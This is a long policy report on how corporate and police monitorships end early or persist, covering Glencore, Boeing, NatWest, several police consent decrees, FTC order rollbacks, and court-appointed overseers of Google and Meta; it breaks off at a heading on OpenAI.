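Cleveland still has its police decree because ending it required a judge's approval, and the judge refused. Most corporate monitors lack that protection. They work under a contract between a company and a prosecutor's office, which the two can agree to end. The company usually wants the monitor gone, so the monitor stays only as long as the prosecutors want one. Some agreements let the prosecutors end the monitorship without the company's consent.

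Presidential terms last four years, and corporate monitorships usually last about three. If monitorships start at random points in a term, about three in four will still be running on the next inauguration day.

### Glencore

Glencore, a Swiss mining and commodity-trading group, settled with American prosecutors in 2022. One of its companies pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the law against foreign bribery, and another to conspiring to manipulate commodity prices (Northey 2025, *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case*). The bribery plea alone carried a fine of more than $428 million and more than $272 million in forfeiture and disgorgement (US Department of Justice, *Glencore Entered Guilty Pleas to Foreign Bribery and Market Manipulation Schemes*). Glencore also accepted two three-year monitorships.

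In the bribery case, Judge Lorna Schofield called the crime "a very serious offense" and added five years' probation to the payments, according to *Glencore ordered to pay $700 million by US judge in bribery case*. Her involvement did not protect the monitors.

The US Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) ended the monitorship in Glencore's market manipulation case on 19 March 2025, the day it was filed. Prosecutors wrote that they had "assessed the facts and circumstances" and were using their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement. They added that Glencore had consented, although the agreement did not require its consent. Because prosecutors were only giving notice, the judge had nothing to decide. The bribery monitorship ended the same month, about 15 months before its three-year term was due to end in June 2026, according to the law firm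 Paul Weiss.

The prosecutors did not explain which facts had persuaded them. Nicodemus (2025), writing for the trade publication Compliance Week, suggested that Glencore may have hit targets for improving its compliance programme, but outsiders have no monitor's report to check this against. The timing suggests that the change of administration mattered too. President Trump had paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law five weeks earlier, and the Justice Department published its new policy on monitors only in May. But the pause can't fully explain the decision, because the department also ended Glencore's monitorship for market manipulation, which the pause did not cover.

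### The other early endings of 2025

In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, ordered prosecutors to review all the division's existing agreements with companies and decide whether to end any early. The law firm Gibson Dunn's annual count, *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), lists two companies whose monitorships ended early that year, Glencore and the bank NatWest Markets. Prosecutors also released at least five other companies from their agreements early. Only one of those five agreements, with the waste company Stericycle, had included a monitor.

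| Company | Agreement | Released in 2025 | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glencore | Guilty pleas, 2022 | March | About 15 months, monitors only |
| Albemarle, chemicals | Non-prosecution, 2023 | April | About 17 months |
| Stericycle, waste | Deferred prosecution, 2022 | April | Some months |
| ABB, engineering | Deferred prosecution, 2022 | June | Almost six months |
| Honeywell UOP, oil technology | Deferred prosecution, 2022 | July | Almost six months |
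| GOL, airline | Deferred prosecution, 2022 | August | About one month |
| NatWest Markets, banking | Guilty plea, 2021 | September | Monitor replaced by self-reporting |

Most of these releases were small concessions, since a company that leaves in June instead of December has already served five-sixths of a three-year term. The department justified them by pointing out that the companies had met their obligations. Paul Weiss called the releases a departure from past practice, though the standard agreements had long allowed them. Stericycle's release may not have shortened its monitoring at all. The company hired its monitor in November 2022 for at least 24 months, so the monitor could have finished by the time of the release. Neither the prosecutors' request to dismiss the charges nor the court's order mentioned the monitor.

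US prosecutors were more careful in removing NatWest's monitor. The bank pleaded guilty in December 2021 to fraud in the markets for US Treasury securities, after prosecutors accused it of violating a 2017 non-prosecution agreement. In the US Department of Justice's *Amendment to Plea Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 August, prosecutors said the bank had made notable progress and no longer needed a monitor. In return, NatWest's obligations would last until 21 December 2026, and its probation would be five years instead of three. The chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify at the end that the bank has met its obligations, and a false certificate could be a crime.

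Under the US Department of Justice's *Enhanced Compliance Self-Reporting Requirements* (2025), NatWest reviews its own compliance, writes two reports and meets prosecutors at least every three months. It must also carry out the monitor's outstanding recommendations. One unfinished task was to replace the system used to check the bank's trading for signs of manipulation, which was central to the original offence. The bank now tests that system itself and reports the results in confidence. Prosecutors can challenge the reports, but they no longer have a monitor inside the bank to tell them what the reports omit.

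The department's 2025 review ended only some monitorships. Gibson Dunn's list of early endings does not include the defence contractor Raytheon or TD Bank, which both received three-year monitors in 2024. Danske Bank also served its full three years of probation, according to *Danske Bank Completes U.S. Justice Department Probation Period* (Chopping, 2025). The two companies that lost their monitors had at least had them for a while. With so few cases and such short explanations, it's hard to tell whether prosecutors decided each case on its merits.

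### How policy swings between administrations

In a 2008 memo, Craig Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and effect on the business. Later memos kept that test but changed the default. In 2018, Brian Benczkowski, who led the Criminal Division in Trump's first term, set the default against monitors. Lisa Monaco, President Biden's deputy attorney general, reversed that change in October 2021.

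Practice changed quickly. When NatWest received its monitor two months after Monaco's announcement, the legal publisher PubKGroup called it "a stark departure" from the previous administration's reluctance to impose monitors. Winston & Strawn's *The Revival of Corporate Monitorships in Global FCPA Resolutions* cited the monitors at Stericycle and Glencore as signs of a revival in foreign bribery cases.

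In March 2023 the new head of the Criminal Division, Kenneth Polite, told prosecutors to start with no presumption for or against a monitor and to consider ten factors, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* explains. Yet Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, described the memo's substance and purpose as "much the same" as Benczkowski's. That was largely true of the written criteria. Both memos told prosecutors to consider the seriousness of the misconduct, the state of the company's controls and the burden of a monitor, and let them decide how much each counted. Criteria this loose give a company or the public little idea of what the next administration will do.

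Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) sets out the current policy and reduces the factors to four: the risk that the company will repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests, whether other government oversight is available and effective, the strength of the compliance programme, and the company's ability to test that programme itself. The second factor would count in favour of a monitor for an AI developer, because no federal agency supervises AI developers as closely as bank examiners supervise banks.

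The Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025. Its first new foreign bribery agreement of the period was with TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company that had paid Guatemalan legislators for years. The bribery continued during and after an earlier federal investigation, and some of the cash came from drug trafficking. The agreement still required the company only to report on itself for two years, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). Statistics that count self-reporting and monitors together can hide the move away from monitors. Using such a combined figure, Gibson Dunn found continuing oversight in 39% of the 2025 agreements for which it had data, down from 52% in 2024 but well above the 23% of 2023.

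The Criminal Division objects to monitors partly because of their cost. Besides capping hourly rates, Galeotti's policy requires a budget for the whole monitorship at the start, which seems a sensible response to bills like the ones Apple and Zimmer received. But high cost is a reason to make monitors cheaper, and abandoning them gives up the drop in violations that Gallo and colleagues measured.

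The division also wants monitors to stick to the risk that the crime will recur. Without limits, a monitor can spend years on problems unrelated to the case. But a monitor with a narrow mandate may miss causes that nobody identified in the settlement. HSBC's monitor found managers pressing internal auditors for more favorable reports, which a review limited to money-laundering controls could easily have missed.

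Friction between monitors and companies is the remaining concern. The policy requires the company, the monitor and the government to hold at least two more meetings a year. These could settle disputes like Apple's before they reach a judge, but they also give the company more chances to argue for a softer review. A monitor who finds serious problems will cause some friction regardless of how often they meet.

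Galeotti argued that the department's own oversight could often bring companies into compliance more efficiently than a monitor could. That depends on having enough prosecutors to read the companies' reports and question them. According to Paul Weiss, the unit that handles foreign bribery shrank from 32 prosecutors in 2024 to 22 in 2025. Compliance Week noted that Charles Duross, the unit's former chief, oversaw 17 monitorships between 2010 and 2014. Without those monitors, prosecutors would have had to do the work themselves or leave it undone.

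### Why judges rarely intervene

The main ruling on judges' powers over these agreements is *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Fokker Services, a Dutch aircraft maintenance company, had broken US sanctions by dealing with customers in Iran, Sudan and Burma. It reported its own violations, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for 18 months. In 2015 Judge Richard Leon refused to suspend the deadline for trial. He thought the deal was far too lenient and objected that prosecutors had charged no individuals and required no independent monitor.

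The appeals court overturned his decision. It held that the Constitution leaves charging decisions, including deferred prosecution agreements, to the executive branch. A judge may check that the delay is really meant to let the company show good conduct, but can't refuse it because the terms seem weak. The court also read narrowly the rule that prosecutors need "leave of court" to drop charges, saying it mainly protects defendants from prosecutors who drop a case and then bring it again. The HSBC ruling a year later applied the same reasoning to the period when an agreement is in force.

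A good argument for this limit is that a judge who could demand tougher terms would be acting as a second prosecutor, leaving the company without a neutral judge. But the limit also means that a judge can't require a monitor at the start or make prosecutors keep one later.

Judges can reject a plea agreement, but once they accept it, their power over a monitorship depends largely on whether it is a condition of probation. Prosecutors enforce an obligation that appears only in the plea agreement, so they can also waive it. If the judge makes the same obligation a condition of probation, the company needs the judge's permission to drop it. The commodity trader Trafigura (2024) wrote to the judge in its bribery case that its continuing compliance obligations were not part of the sentence, and the government had taken the same position.

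That second route was still in use in 2025. Gibson Dunn's table of the year's settlements includes court-appointed monitors for two shipping companies, Eagle Ship Management and Eurobulk, which pleaded guilty to pollution offences. Both agreements run for four years. The department's environmental lawyers, who handled those cases, are not bound by Criminal Division policy.

### Boeing

Each of the last three administrations has taken a different position on whether Boeing needs a monitor. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged that Boeing had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about software that played a part in both crashes. They signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company in January 2021, in the last two weeks of Trump's first term. It required Boeing to pay about $2.5 billion and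 improve its compliance programme. Prosecutors decided a monitor was unnecessary, partly because they did not think the misconduct was widespread. Boeing would instead report on its own progress for three years.

On 5 January 2024, two days before those three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in mid-flight. In May the Biden administration's Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper compliance programme. Boeing disagreed, but in July it accepted a plea agreement that included a three-year monitor. Three years of self-reporting had not prevented the alleged breach, and although the department had received Boeing's reports, it declared the breach only after an accident.

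Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected to a provision that made diversity a consideration in choosing the monitor. He also objected that the court had almost no part in the choice and that following the monitor's advice was not a condition of probation. This second objection concerned the same weakness that let prosecutors end Glencore's monitorships three months later. But the rejection left the case unfinished when Trump returned to office, and the new administration negotiated a different deal.

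That deal, made in May 2025, was a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to retain an "independent compliance consultant" for two years. Gibson Dunn compared the consultant's terms with those of the monitors at Glencore, Raytheon and TD Bank, and concluded that the two roles differ in more than name. Boeing selects the consultant, subject to the department's approval, and they write the work plan together. The consultant may watch Boeing test its own programme, whereas a monitor would typically run separate tests. Boeing can reject any recommendation if it gives a reason, while a monitored company must adopt every recommendation unless it persuades the department otherwise. The agreement does not specify which records and staff the consultant can see.

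The consultant is a borderline case under the definition used for police and corporate monitors. A government agreement requires the role and prosecutors approve the appointment, but the company controls much of the work. The consultant resembles Facebook's early privacy assessors more than Microsoft's technical committee.

O'Connor dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025. He disagreed with the department's view that dismissal served the public interest, but he found no bad faith and concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse. Relatives of people who died in the crashes had opposed the deal and had a right to be heard, but they could not keep the case going. The case ended without a monitor, although O'Connor had wanted more control over one.

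### Agency orders

An agency that issues its own order can often withdraw it without going to court. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, ended settlements with Apple and U.S. Bank that would have kept both companies under monitoring for years, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Puts Early Stop to Monitoring of Apple and US Bank*. Both had already paid their penalties, so ending the settlements mainly ended the oversight.

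The FTC has done something similar for an AI company. Rytr sells a writing assistant that once included a tool for producing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive people and of unfairly offering a service that could generate reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled by accepting a ban on selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the final order that December in a 3–2 vote. The order did not require a monitor, but the FTC issues orders that do under the same law.

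The White House's July 2025 AI strategy, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the government review all FTC final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This covers orders from every administration, while a separate recommendation covers investigations that began under Biden. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number of affected orders at more than a dozen. Sam Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the FTC, predicted "a free-for-all for the most connected companies".

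The AI Action Plan does not formally bind agencies (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The FTC nevertheless wrote in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* of 22 December 2025 that the plan "requires" the review. The order was the FTC's first action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy (*FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

By law, the FTC can set aside an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. For Rytr, it relied on the public interest and did not claim that the company's conduct had changed. The FTC must normally give a company notice of the proposed change and 30 days to reply, but Rytr consented and waived that step. The FTC then had to weigh the need to change the order against the need to keep it. It reasoned that the original complaint had never described a violation of the law, so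 there was no reason to keep the order.

The FTC's criticism of the complaint is fairly strong, though reasonable lawyers could disagree with it. The complaint described users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any. Andrew Ferguson had made this point when he voted against the case in 2024, comparing Rytr to the makers of pencils and printers. The earlier majority thought the tool had almost no honest use, because it wrote detailed reviews of things its user might never have tried.

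The FTC's membership had changed between the two decisions. Ferguson had become chairman, and only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They voted 2–0 to undo an order that three commissioners had approved a year earlier. Nobody was in a good position to appeal, because the right to challenge an FTC order in court belongs by law to the party under the order, and Rytr wanted the order gone.

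In the Rytr decision, the FTC cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", as an example of AI enforcement it would continue. The FTC also cannot remove every order on its list as easily as it removed Rytr's. If a court entered the injunction or consent decree, the FTC has to ask a judge to change it, under the same Rule 60(b)(5) tests that kept Cleveland's decree in force.

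## What lasted after the monitors left

Losing a monitor early does less harm if the reforms continue without one. A police department may keep its new written rules, which remain official policy until somebody repeals them. It may also keep working systems, such as a database that flags officers with repeated complaints, but those need money, staff and supervisors who act on the warnings. Both are meant to improve conduct, which is harder to sustain or measure than either. A department can keep every rule but stop using the database and go back to treating people as it did before the court order.

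### Pittsburgh a year later

In September 2002 Pittsburgh's police became the first department to leave a federal decree, though the city office that investigates complaints stayed under it. *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (Davis, Henderson and Ortiz, 2005) followed the department for a year, starting six months after the exit. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, ran the study with Justice Department funding. The researchers interviewed police commanders and community leaders, held focus groups with officers and watched the department inspect itself. They collected 129 anonymous questionnaires from officers, with only seven refusals. They also surveyed about 400 residents of a racially mixed area by telephone, repeating many questions from a survey done in the decree's last year.

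The rules and systems had survived. Supervisors still had to log in every day to the early-warning database, which compares officers' records with those of their colleagues. The decree had required 14 kinds of data, and the department collected 18. Commanders still met every quarter to discuss the officers the database flagged. The department had also taken over the monitor's inspections, in which staff visited each station and read about a fifth of the personnel files. When a researcher went along, the inspectors found that some supervisors were not checking on flagged officers often enough. All this continued through a budget crisis in which the city laid off more than 100 officers.

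Officers accepted the reforms less readily. In the questionnaire, 54% said the reforms had increased accountability, but 79% said they had made officers less proactive. The police union had opposed the decree and had no part in negotiating it. Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reforms, was still in charge, so the study could not show whether the systems would outlast him.

Residents also lost information. The monitor's quarterly reports had included figures on stops, searches and the use of force. After he left, the city refused to give a civic group most of the data it asked for. Overall, the share of surveyed residents who thought excessive force was common barely changed, from 45% to 47%. But it rose from 60% to 70% among Black respondents and fell from 35% to 26% among white respondents.

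### Three cities over a longer period

Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, used up to ten years of data from after the monitors left. Eleven of the 24 places that came under federal oversight between 1994 and 2008 had reached substantial compliance, but only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were willing or able to share data on outcomes. Chanin also interviewed officials, monitors and community leaders, but had too little data from before the reforms to draw conclusions about cause.

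| City | Oversight of police ended | Complaints | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2002 | 48% higher in the six years after the decree than during it | 38% higher in 2006–2012 than in 2003–2005 |
| Washington | 2008 | 771 in 2007, 1,259 in 2009 | Fell in 2008 and 2009, roughly flat until a 23% rise in 2012 |
| Cincinnati | 2007 | Excessive force complaints fell 36% from 2006 to 2012 | Fell 46% from 2002 to 2012 |

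The rise in Pittsburgh's complaints, from an average of 556 a year to 822, probably overstates the change. The figures come from a citizen review board that the city set up in 1997 after a referendum, and complaints were already climbing while the monitor was there. If that climb had simply continued, the later average would still have been higher. But Chanin also found a jump beyond the existing trend after the decree ended, and the department was disciplining fewer officers.

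The figures on force suggest that the chief mattered more than the monitor. Use of force rose 38% between two periods, and the police had no monitor in either, because the monitor had stopped overseeing them by 2003. Chief McNeilly left in January 2006, between the two periods. He had offered to discuss the decree with the incoming mayor, a longtime political opponent, who never took up the offer. Assaults on officers also rose after McNeilly left, so some of the extra force may have been a response to more violent encounters.

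Pittsburgh's later leaders were less open to scrutiny. After the police arrested protesters at the G-20 summit in 2009, the city went to court to keep records from the citizen review board, and the mayor replaced five of the board's seven members. In 2014 a new mayor said the police were "on the verge of another consent decree". Chanin did not examine whether supervisors still used the early-warning database, so it is unclear whether its use declined before police conduct got worse or continued while that happened.

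The evidence from Washington is mixed. Its monitor, Michael Bromwich, who later monitored Apple, called the reforms a model for the country. Complaints then jumped, while recorded uses of force fell and payouts in force lawsuits unrelated to protests kept declining. Complaints can rise because policing gets worse or because complaining gets easier. Chanin doubted the second explanation because the process had been simplified years earlier. Police also arrested more than 90 of the department's officers between 2009 and 2012, although its early-warning system was supposed to catch problems sooner.

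Cincinnati is the best example of lasting reform. It agreed to federal oversight of its police in 2002, a year after an officer killed an unarmed Black teenager and riots followed. Police use of force kept falling after the oversight ended in 2007, while crime was fairly stable. Complaints fell even though residents could now file them by phone, by email or anonymously.

Cincinnati's success on force clearly did not solve its problem with police stops. *Cincinnati re-commits to Collaborative Agreement amid racial disparity concerns* (Costello, 2026) reported an outside finding that officers had stopped Black residents at significantly disproportionate rates over the past 15 years, all after federal oversight ended, though disparities alone don't prove discrimination. The Collaborative Agreement is a separate settlement that the city made with community groups and the police union in the same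 period as the federal one. City leaders, police officials and community advocates met on 16 July to recommit to it (Shakur, 2026, *Cincinnati leaders recommit to Collaborative Agreement reforms, address racial disparities in policing*). Residents can still use the agreement as a standard to hold officials to, 19 years after federal oversight ended.

### What replaced the dropped federal decrees

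Minneapolis and Louisville never got a federal monitor, but both promised to carry out the reforms after the Justice Department dropped their cases in May 2025.

Mayor Jacob Frey put that promise into the City of Minneapolis' *Executive Order 2025-01* (2025), which he signed two weeks after the judge dismissed the federal case. It tells city staff to carry out every reform in the proposed decree that does not duplicate or conflict with an existing state settlement. Employees who do not make a good-faith effort can lose their jobs. But the order gives nobody outside the city government a right to enforce it, and it lasts only until a later mayor revokes it.

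The state settlement is much harder to undo. Minneapolis made it in 2023 with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which had investigated the police under state law. According to the department's *State Court Enforceable Agreement Is Binding and Isn’t Going Anywhere*, only the court can end it, once the city has reached full and sustained compliance. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the department could reopen its investigation and lawsuit if the police stop complying. The settlement's monitor, Effective Law Enforcement for All (ELEFA), started work in March 2024 and stayed when the federal case collapsed. In his order, Frey asked the city attorney how ELEFA could check the federal reforms too.

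Progress has been slow even with a court behind it. The City of Minneapolis' *Updates related to the Minnesota Department of Human Rights Settlement Agreement* (2026) summarises ELEFA's fourth report, which covers the six months to March 2026. In that period, a federal operation called Operation Metro Surge significantly affected the police for more than two months, so the federal government was still affecting the reforms after dropping its own case. ELEFA also found that the police had often coached officers whose cases called for harsher discipline, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis misused police coaching* (2026). On 8 December, Glover's *Minneapolis police reforms report* (2026) described a new report that found some progress, but with major parts of the work unfinished and training behind.

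Louisville had no state settlement to fall back on. Louisville Public Media's *Louisville consent decree* (2025) reports that the city did not oppose the dismissal because Mayor Craig Greenberg thought "the writing was on the wall". The Justice Department then argued that the city no longer needed a monitor or a court because it had promised to make the changes voluntarily, so the promise made the enforceable agreement easier to drop.

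Greenberg replaced the decree with a five-year local plan called the Community Commitment, which includes all the reforms the city had already accepted. He proposed spending half of the $1.4 million a year that the decree would have required for monitoring. He chose ELEFA, the Minneapolis monitor, after a process that included public input. WDRB, a local television station, reported that ELEFA has a renewable contract, publishes two reports a year and answers to a commission whose members the mayor picks.

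In its first report, released in August 2026, ELEFA praised the board that reviews critical incidents but called for urgent improvement in how officers respond to mental health crises, according to WDRB's *Independent monitor releases first report on LMPD reform efforts*. Greenberg and the police chief agreed that this had to be a priority. By November the police had finished one of 13 reform areas, use of force, and the Metro Council had not passed the plan, according to *Louisville's Police Reform Plan Lags* (2026) in The Louisville Focal, a local news site.

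Louisville's permanent watchdog is also weak. WDRB's *Louisville's police chief responds to call for action* reports that in August the city's Office of Inspector General demanded immediate action over records that showed officers searching Black drivers more than twice as often. Three months later the inspector general, Ed Harness, said his office could not enforce its recommendations, according to The Louisville Focal's *Louisville's police watchdog says LMPD can ignore his findings* (2026).

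ELEFA monitors both cities, so comparing them shows what a court adds. A mayor of Louisville can let ELEFA's contract lapse, while a mayor of Minneapolis would need a judge to release the city from the state settlement. It is less clear whether the court has made reform faster. Neither city is close to finishing, and Minneapolis has had its monitor for about 18 months longer. The court's protection is also untested, because no mayor or state administration has yet tried to end the settlement.

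### Companies after the monitor

The main evidence on repeat offending is Gallo and colleagues' finding that corporate violations fell while a monitor was present and then returned to their old level. It covers only conduct, so it doesn't show what happened to the companies' compliance systems. Researchers could visit a police station and see whether its database was still running. For companies, the equivalent information is in confidential reports like HSBC's, and nobody publishes a follow-up after the monitor leaves. We therefore can't tell whether the typical company cut its compliance staff, let its software lapse, or kept everything in place while managers stopped paying attention, though the answer would matter to a prosecutor designing the next monitorship.

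The Justice Department's annual count of successful agreements covers only the time before a company is released, so a company that offends again a year later still counts as a success.

Individual repeat offences are also poor evidence that a monitor failed, because almost any large company will break some rule again. How often companies repeat the offence that brought in the monitor would be more useful evidence, but there is no official count.

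Martinez's proposed public report at the end of a monitorship would help outsiders judge the monitor's work, but it would come too early to show what lasted. That would require a second review, a year or two later, of the same systems the monitor had tested.

### Conditions that went with lasting reform

A committed leader is the most obvious condition for reforms to last. Davis and colleagues credited much of Pittsburgh's quick progress to McNeilly, and the decline after he left supports their view. But Washington's chief, Cathy Lanier, also backed the reforms, calling them "the status quo now", and complaints in her department still jumped. Relying on one person is also risky because police chiefs change often. Chicago's superintendent, Larry Snelling, is retiring with the decree about a third complete. The monitor, Maggie Hickey, called this a test of whether the reforms are built into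 how the department works, according to WTTW News.

Cincinnati began with wider agreement than Pittsburgh, since its police union and community groups signed their own settlement while Pittsburgh's union fought the decree. Chanin suggested that winning over groups like the union might explain Cincinnati's success but did not test the idea. Pittsburgh's systems kept running for at least a year and a half despite officers' resentment, so a determined chief can manage without their support for a while. In Cincinnati, wide agreement did not close the racial gap in police stops.

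Cincinnati also kept the outside complaints agency that the reforms had created, which published figures every year. Pittsburgh had an outside body too, its citizen review board, so having one is not enough to make reforms last. A judge ruled in 2002 that the board could not compel officers to testify, and the mayor was later able to replace most of its members. Louisville's commission and inspector general have similar weaknesses.

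The length of oversight does not separate the successes from the failures among these cities. Pittsburgh and Cincinnati each had about five years, and Washington had seven. In the corporate evidence, though, changes lasted longer where the monitor stayed longer. A gradual exit may help. When Los Angeles left its decree in 2009, a transition agreement let the judge order more oversight until the police had dealt with the remaining problems. Pittsburgh also left in stages, but the court kept only the complaints office under oversight, so Pittsburgh's decline is weak evidence of whether a staged exit would have held the police department to its reforms.

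The evidence for all these conditions comes from the three cities that shared their data. If departments that let their reforms lapse stopped keeping good figures or chose not to share them, the full record is worse than the record of these three cities. Chanin found a similar pattern outside policing, in Arizona's juvenile prisons, which got worse at suicide prevention and education after federal control ended in 2007.

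Chanin recommended periodic outside check-ups after a monitor leaves, by either Justice Department lawyers or a public agency like the one New Jersey created. The events of 2025 are a reason to prefer the state agency, because federal lawyers checking on a city that year would have worked for a department that was closing investigations and retracting its own findings.

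## Outside oversight of AI developers in late 2026

Several AI developers already have outside overseers, but none of the main arrangements has a court-appointed monitor whose job is to check whether advanced models are safe. Experience with police and corporate monitors suggests four questions to ask about each: who appointed the overseer, what it may see, who hears its findings, and who can end the arrangement.

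| Arrangement | Source of the appointment | What the overseer may see | Who hears the findings | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's technical committee | Federal judge, mostly from both sides' nominees | Documents and information on demand; source code under a separate agreement | Justice Department and states, who report to the judge | The judge |
| Meta's auditor | Federal consent judgment | Staff, systems, raw data and internal messages relevant to the terms | Committee of up to six state attorneys general | The judge |
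| OpenAI's safety committee | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Safety processes; its chair attends company board meetings | The nonprofit's board; states meet other OpenAI officials | OpenAI and California together, in writing |
| White House accord auditors | Each company | Whatever the company allows | The company | The company |

### Google's technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, DC, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. His final judgment, which took effect in February 2026, restricts the exclusive contracts through which Google distributes products including its search engine and its AI chatbot, the Gemini app. Google must also share some search data with competitors. A five-member technical committee helps to enforce the judgment, much as one did in the Microsoft case in the 2000s. The committee deals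 with competition, so it can look into a contract that makes Gemini the default assistant on a phone but has no mandate to test whether Gemini is dangerous.

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January. The Justice Department had nominated Tammy Savage, who became chair. A coalition of states led by Colorado had nominated Gerry Campbell, and Google had nominated John Abowd, a professor. These three propose the other two members, so Google's nominee is outnumbered two to one in that decision.

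The parties then argued for weeks about the terms of the job, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). The Justice Department and the states wanted full-time members on renewable three-year terms, paid like senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members on one-year terms, with pay closer to that of expert witnesses. Its lawyer said most of the substantial work would probably fall in the first year. Mehta asked whether yearly terms would mean revisiting pay less than a year into the work. Google had a fair point that part-time work shouldn't earn a full-time salary, but a member whose contract comes up every year has to negotiate regularly with the company under review.

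The three members did not start full work until 30 March, more than nine weeks after their appointment, because they had to settle contracts on pay, confidentiality and indemnity. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, the committee had by then set up its own legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and chosen candidates for the last two seats. When it demanded documents about Google's existing deals to supply other companies with search results, Google began to produce them within four days.

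Other requests went more slowly. On 2 April the committee asked to interview a Google employee who knew about security standards, to plan how to protect the information it would receive. A month later Google had not named anyone. The agreement covering source code and algorithms was still a draft, and the two sides were negotiating how much detail the committee's bills must contain. The plaintiffs had also rejected Google's first choice of internal compliance officer and approved its second. None of this amounts to obstruction on the scale of Apple's fight with Michael Bromwich. But the judgment lasts six years, and Mehta expected the committee to need the first year to get organised. Competitors were unlikely to receive any data before late 2026.

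Google pays for the committee, but the plaintiffs approve its annual budget and staff, and Google gets notice. This protects the committee from Google but leaves it dependent on the plaintiffs. If the Justice Department lost interest, it might delay approvals, which would weaken the committee even if nobody asked the judge to abolish it.

Ending the committee early would be much harder. Unless Google won an appeal, Mehta would have to agree, and lawyers for 48 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and Puerto Rico signed the May report alongside the Justice Department. Most of them are in a separate case led by Colorado, so they would still have their own lawsuit if the federal government gave up. The federal case has outlasted two changes of president. The first Trump administration filed it in 2020, the Biden administration took it to trial, and the second Trump administration argued for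 the remedies. It has lasted partly because both parties have wanted to restrain Google's power over search. Oversight of AI safety may not have the same support.

### Meta's auditor

Meta's August 2026 settlement over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram also created a monitor. Thirty-three states had brought the federal case in 2023, and 29 took it to trial on 18 August. Eight days later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment that puts into effect an agreement with 51 attorneys general, while Texas made its own deal.

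The judgment provides for an independent auditor and defines the duties, so the auditor is a monitor in the sense used for police departments and banks. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the auditor may have access to any non-privileged information, staff, systems and records reasonably relevant to Meta's performance of the terms, including raw data and internal communications. This is a much better starting point than Facebook's old privacy assessors had, since they worked largely from the controls the company had described to them.

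Some of the duties are also easy to test. Meta must use software to estimate users' ages, and the agreement caps how often the software may mistake a teenager for an adult. For 13- to 15-year-olds, the cap on Meta's own methods is 7% in the first year and 5% in the second. An accredited outside tester must check each method every year. Meta must also report how many accounts it has removed because the user was under 13, and the auditor must confirm the number by examining how Meta recorded and counted the removals.

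Other duties give the company more discretion. Meta must build a model that predicts which users are under 13, but Meta sets its own yearly targets for using the model. If Meta misses a target, it has to explain the shortfall to the auditor.

The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of at most six attorneys general, whom the settling states appoint. An election in one state can therefore change no more than one seat. The court keeps the power to enforce and modify the judgment. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor leaves 120 days after the fifth final report. If the reports come once a year, Meta will spend nearly half the ten years without an auditor. Gallo and colleagues found that companies' violations returned to their old level once the monitor had gone. The attorneys general could still go back to court, but they would have to find any violations themselves.

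One of Meta's obligations also depends on the FTC, a federal agency that did not join the settlement. Meta agreed to build its under-13 model on the condition that the states release certain claims about its use of children's data for that purpose and that the FTC's current policy on enforcing the federal children's privacy law remain in effect. If a future FTC withdrew the policy, Meta could argue that it no longer had to build the model, even if all 51 attorneys general still wanted it.

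Without a settlement, the states might have ended up with an order like New Mexico's. New Mexico pursued Meta separately and won a court order earlier in August. Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that the order has no independent auditor, so New Mexico will have to monitor Meta with its own staff. A company in settlement talks may accept a monitor in exchange for certainty about the money or the claims it still faces, but a judge deciding a contested case can't offer that exchange. One pair of cases can't establish that settlements are generally the better route, and Judge Denise Cote imposed a monitor on Apple after a trial.

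The auditor's authority is limited to the terms of the settlement. Meta also trains large general-purpose models, but the auditor's described duties don't include testing them for dangerous abilities.

### OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware

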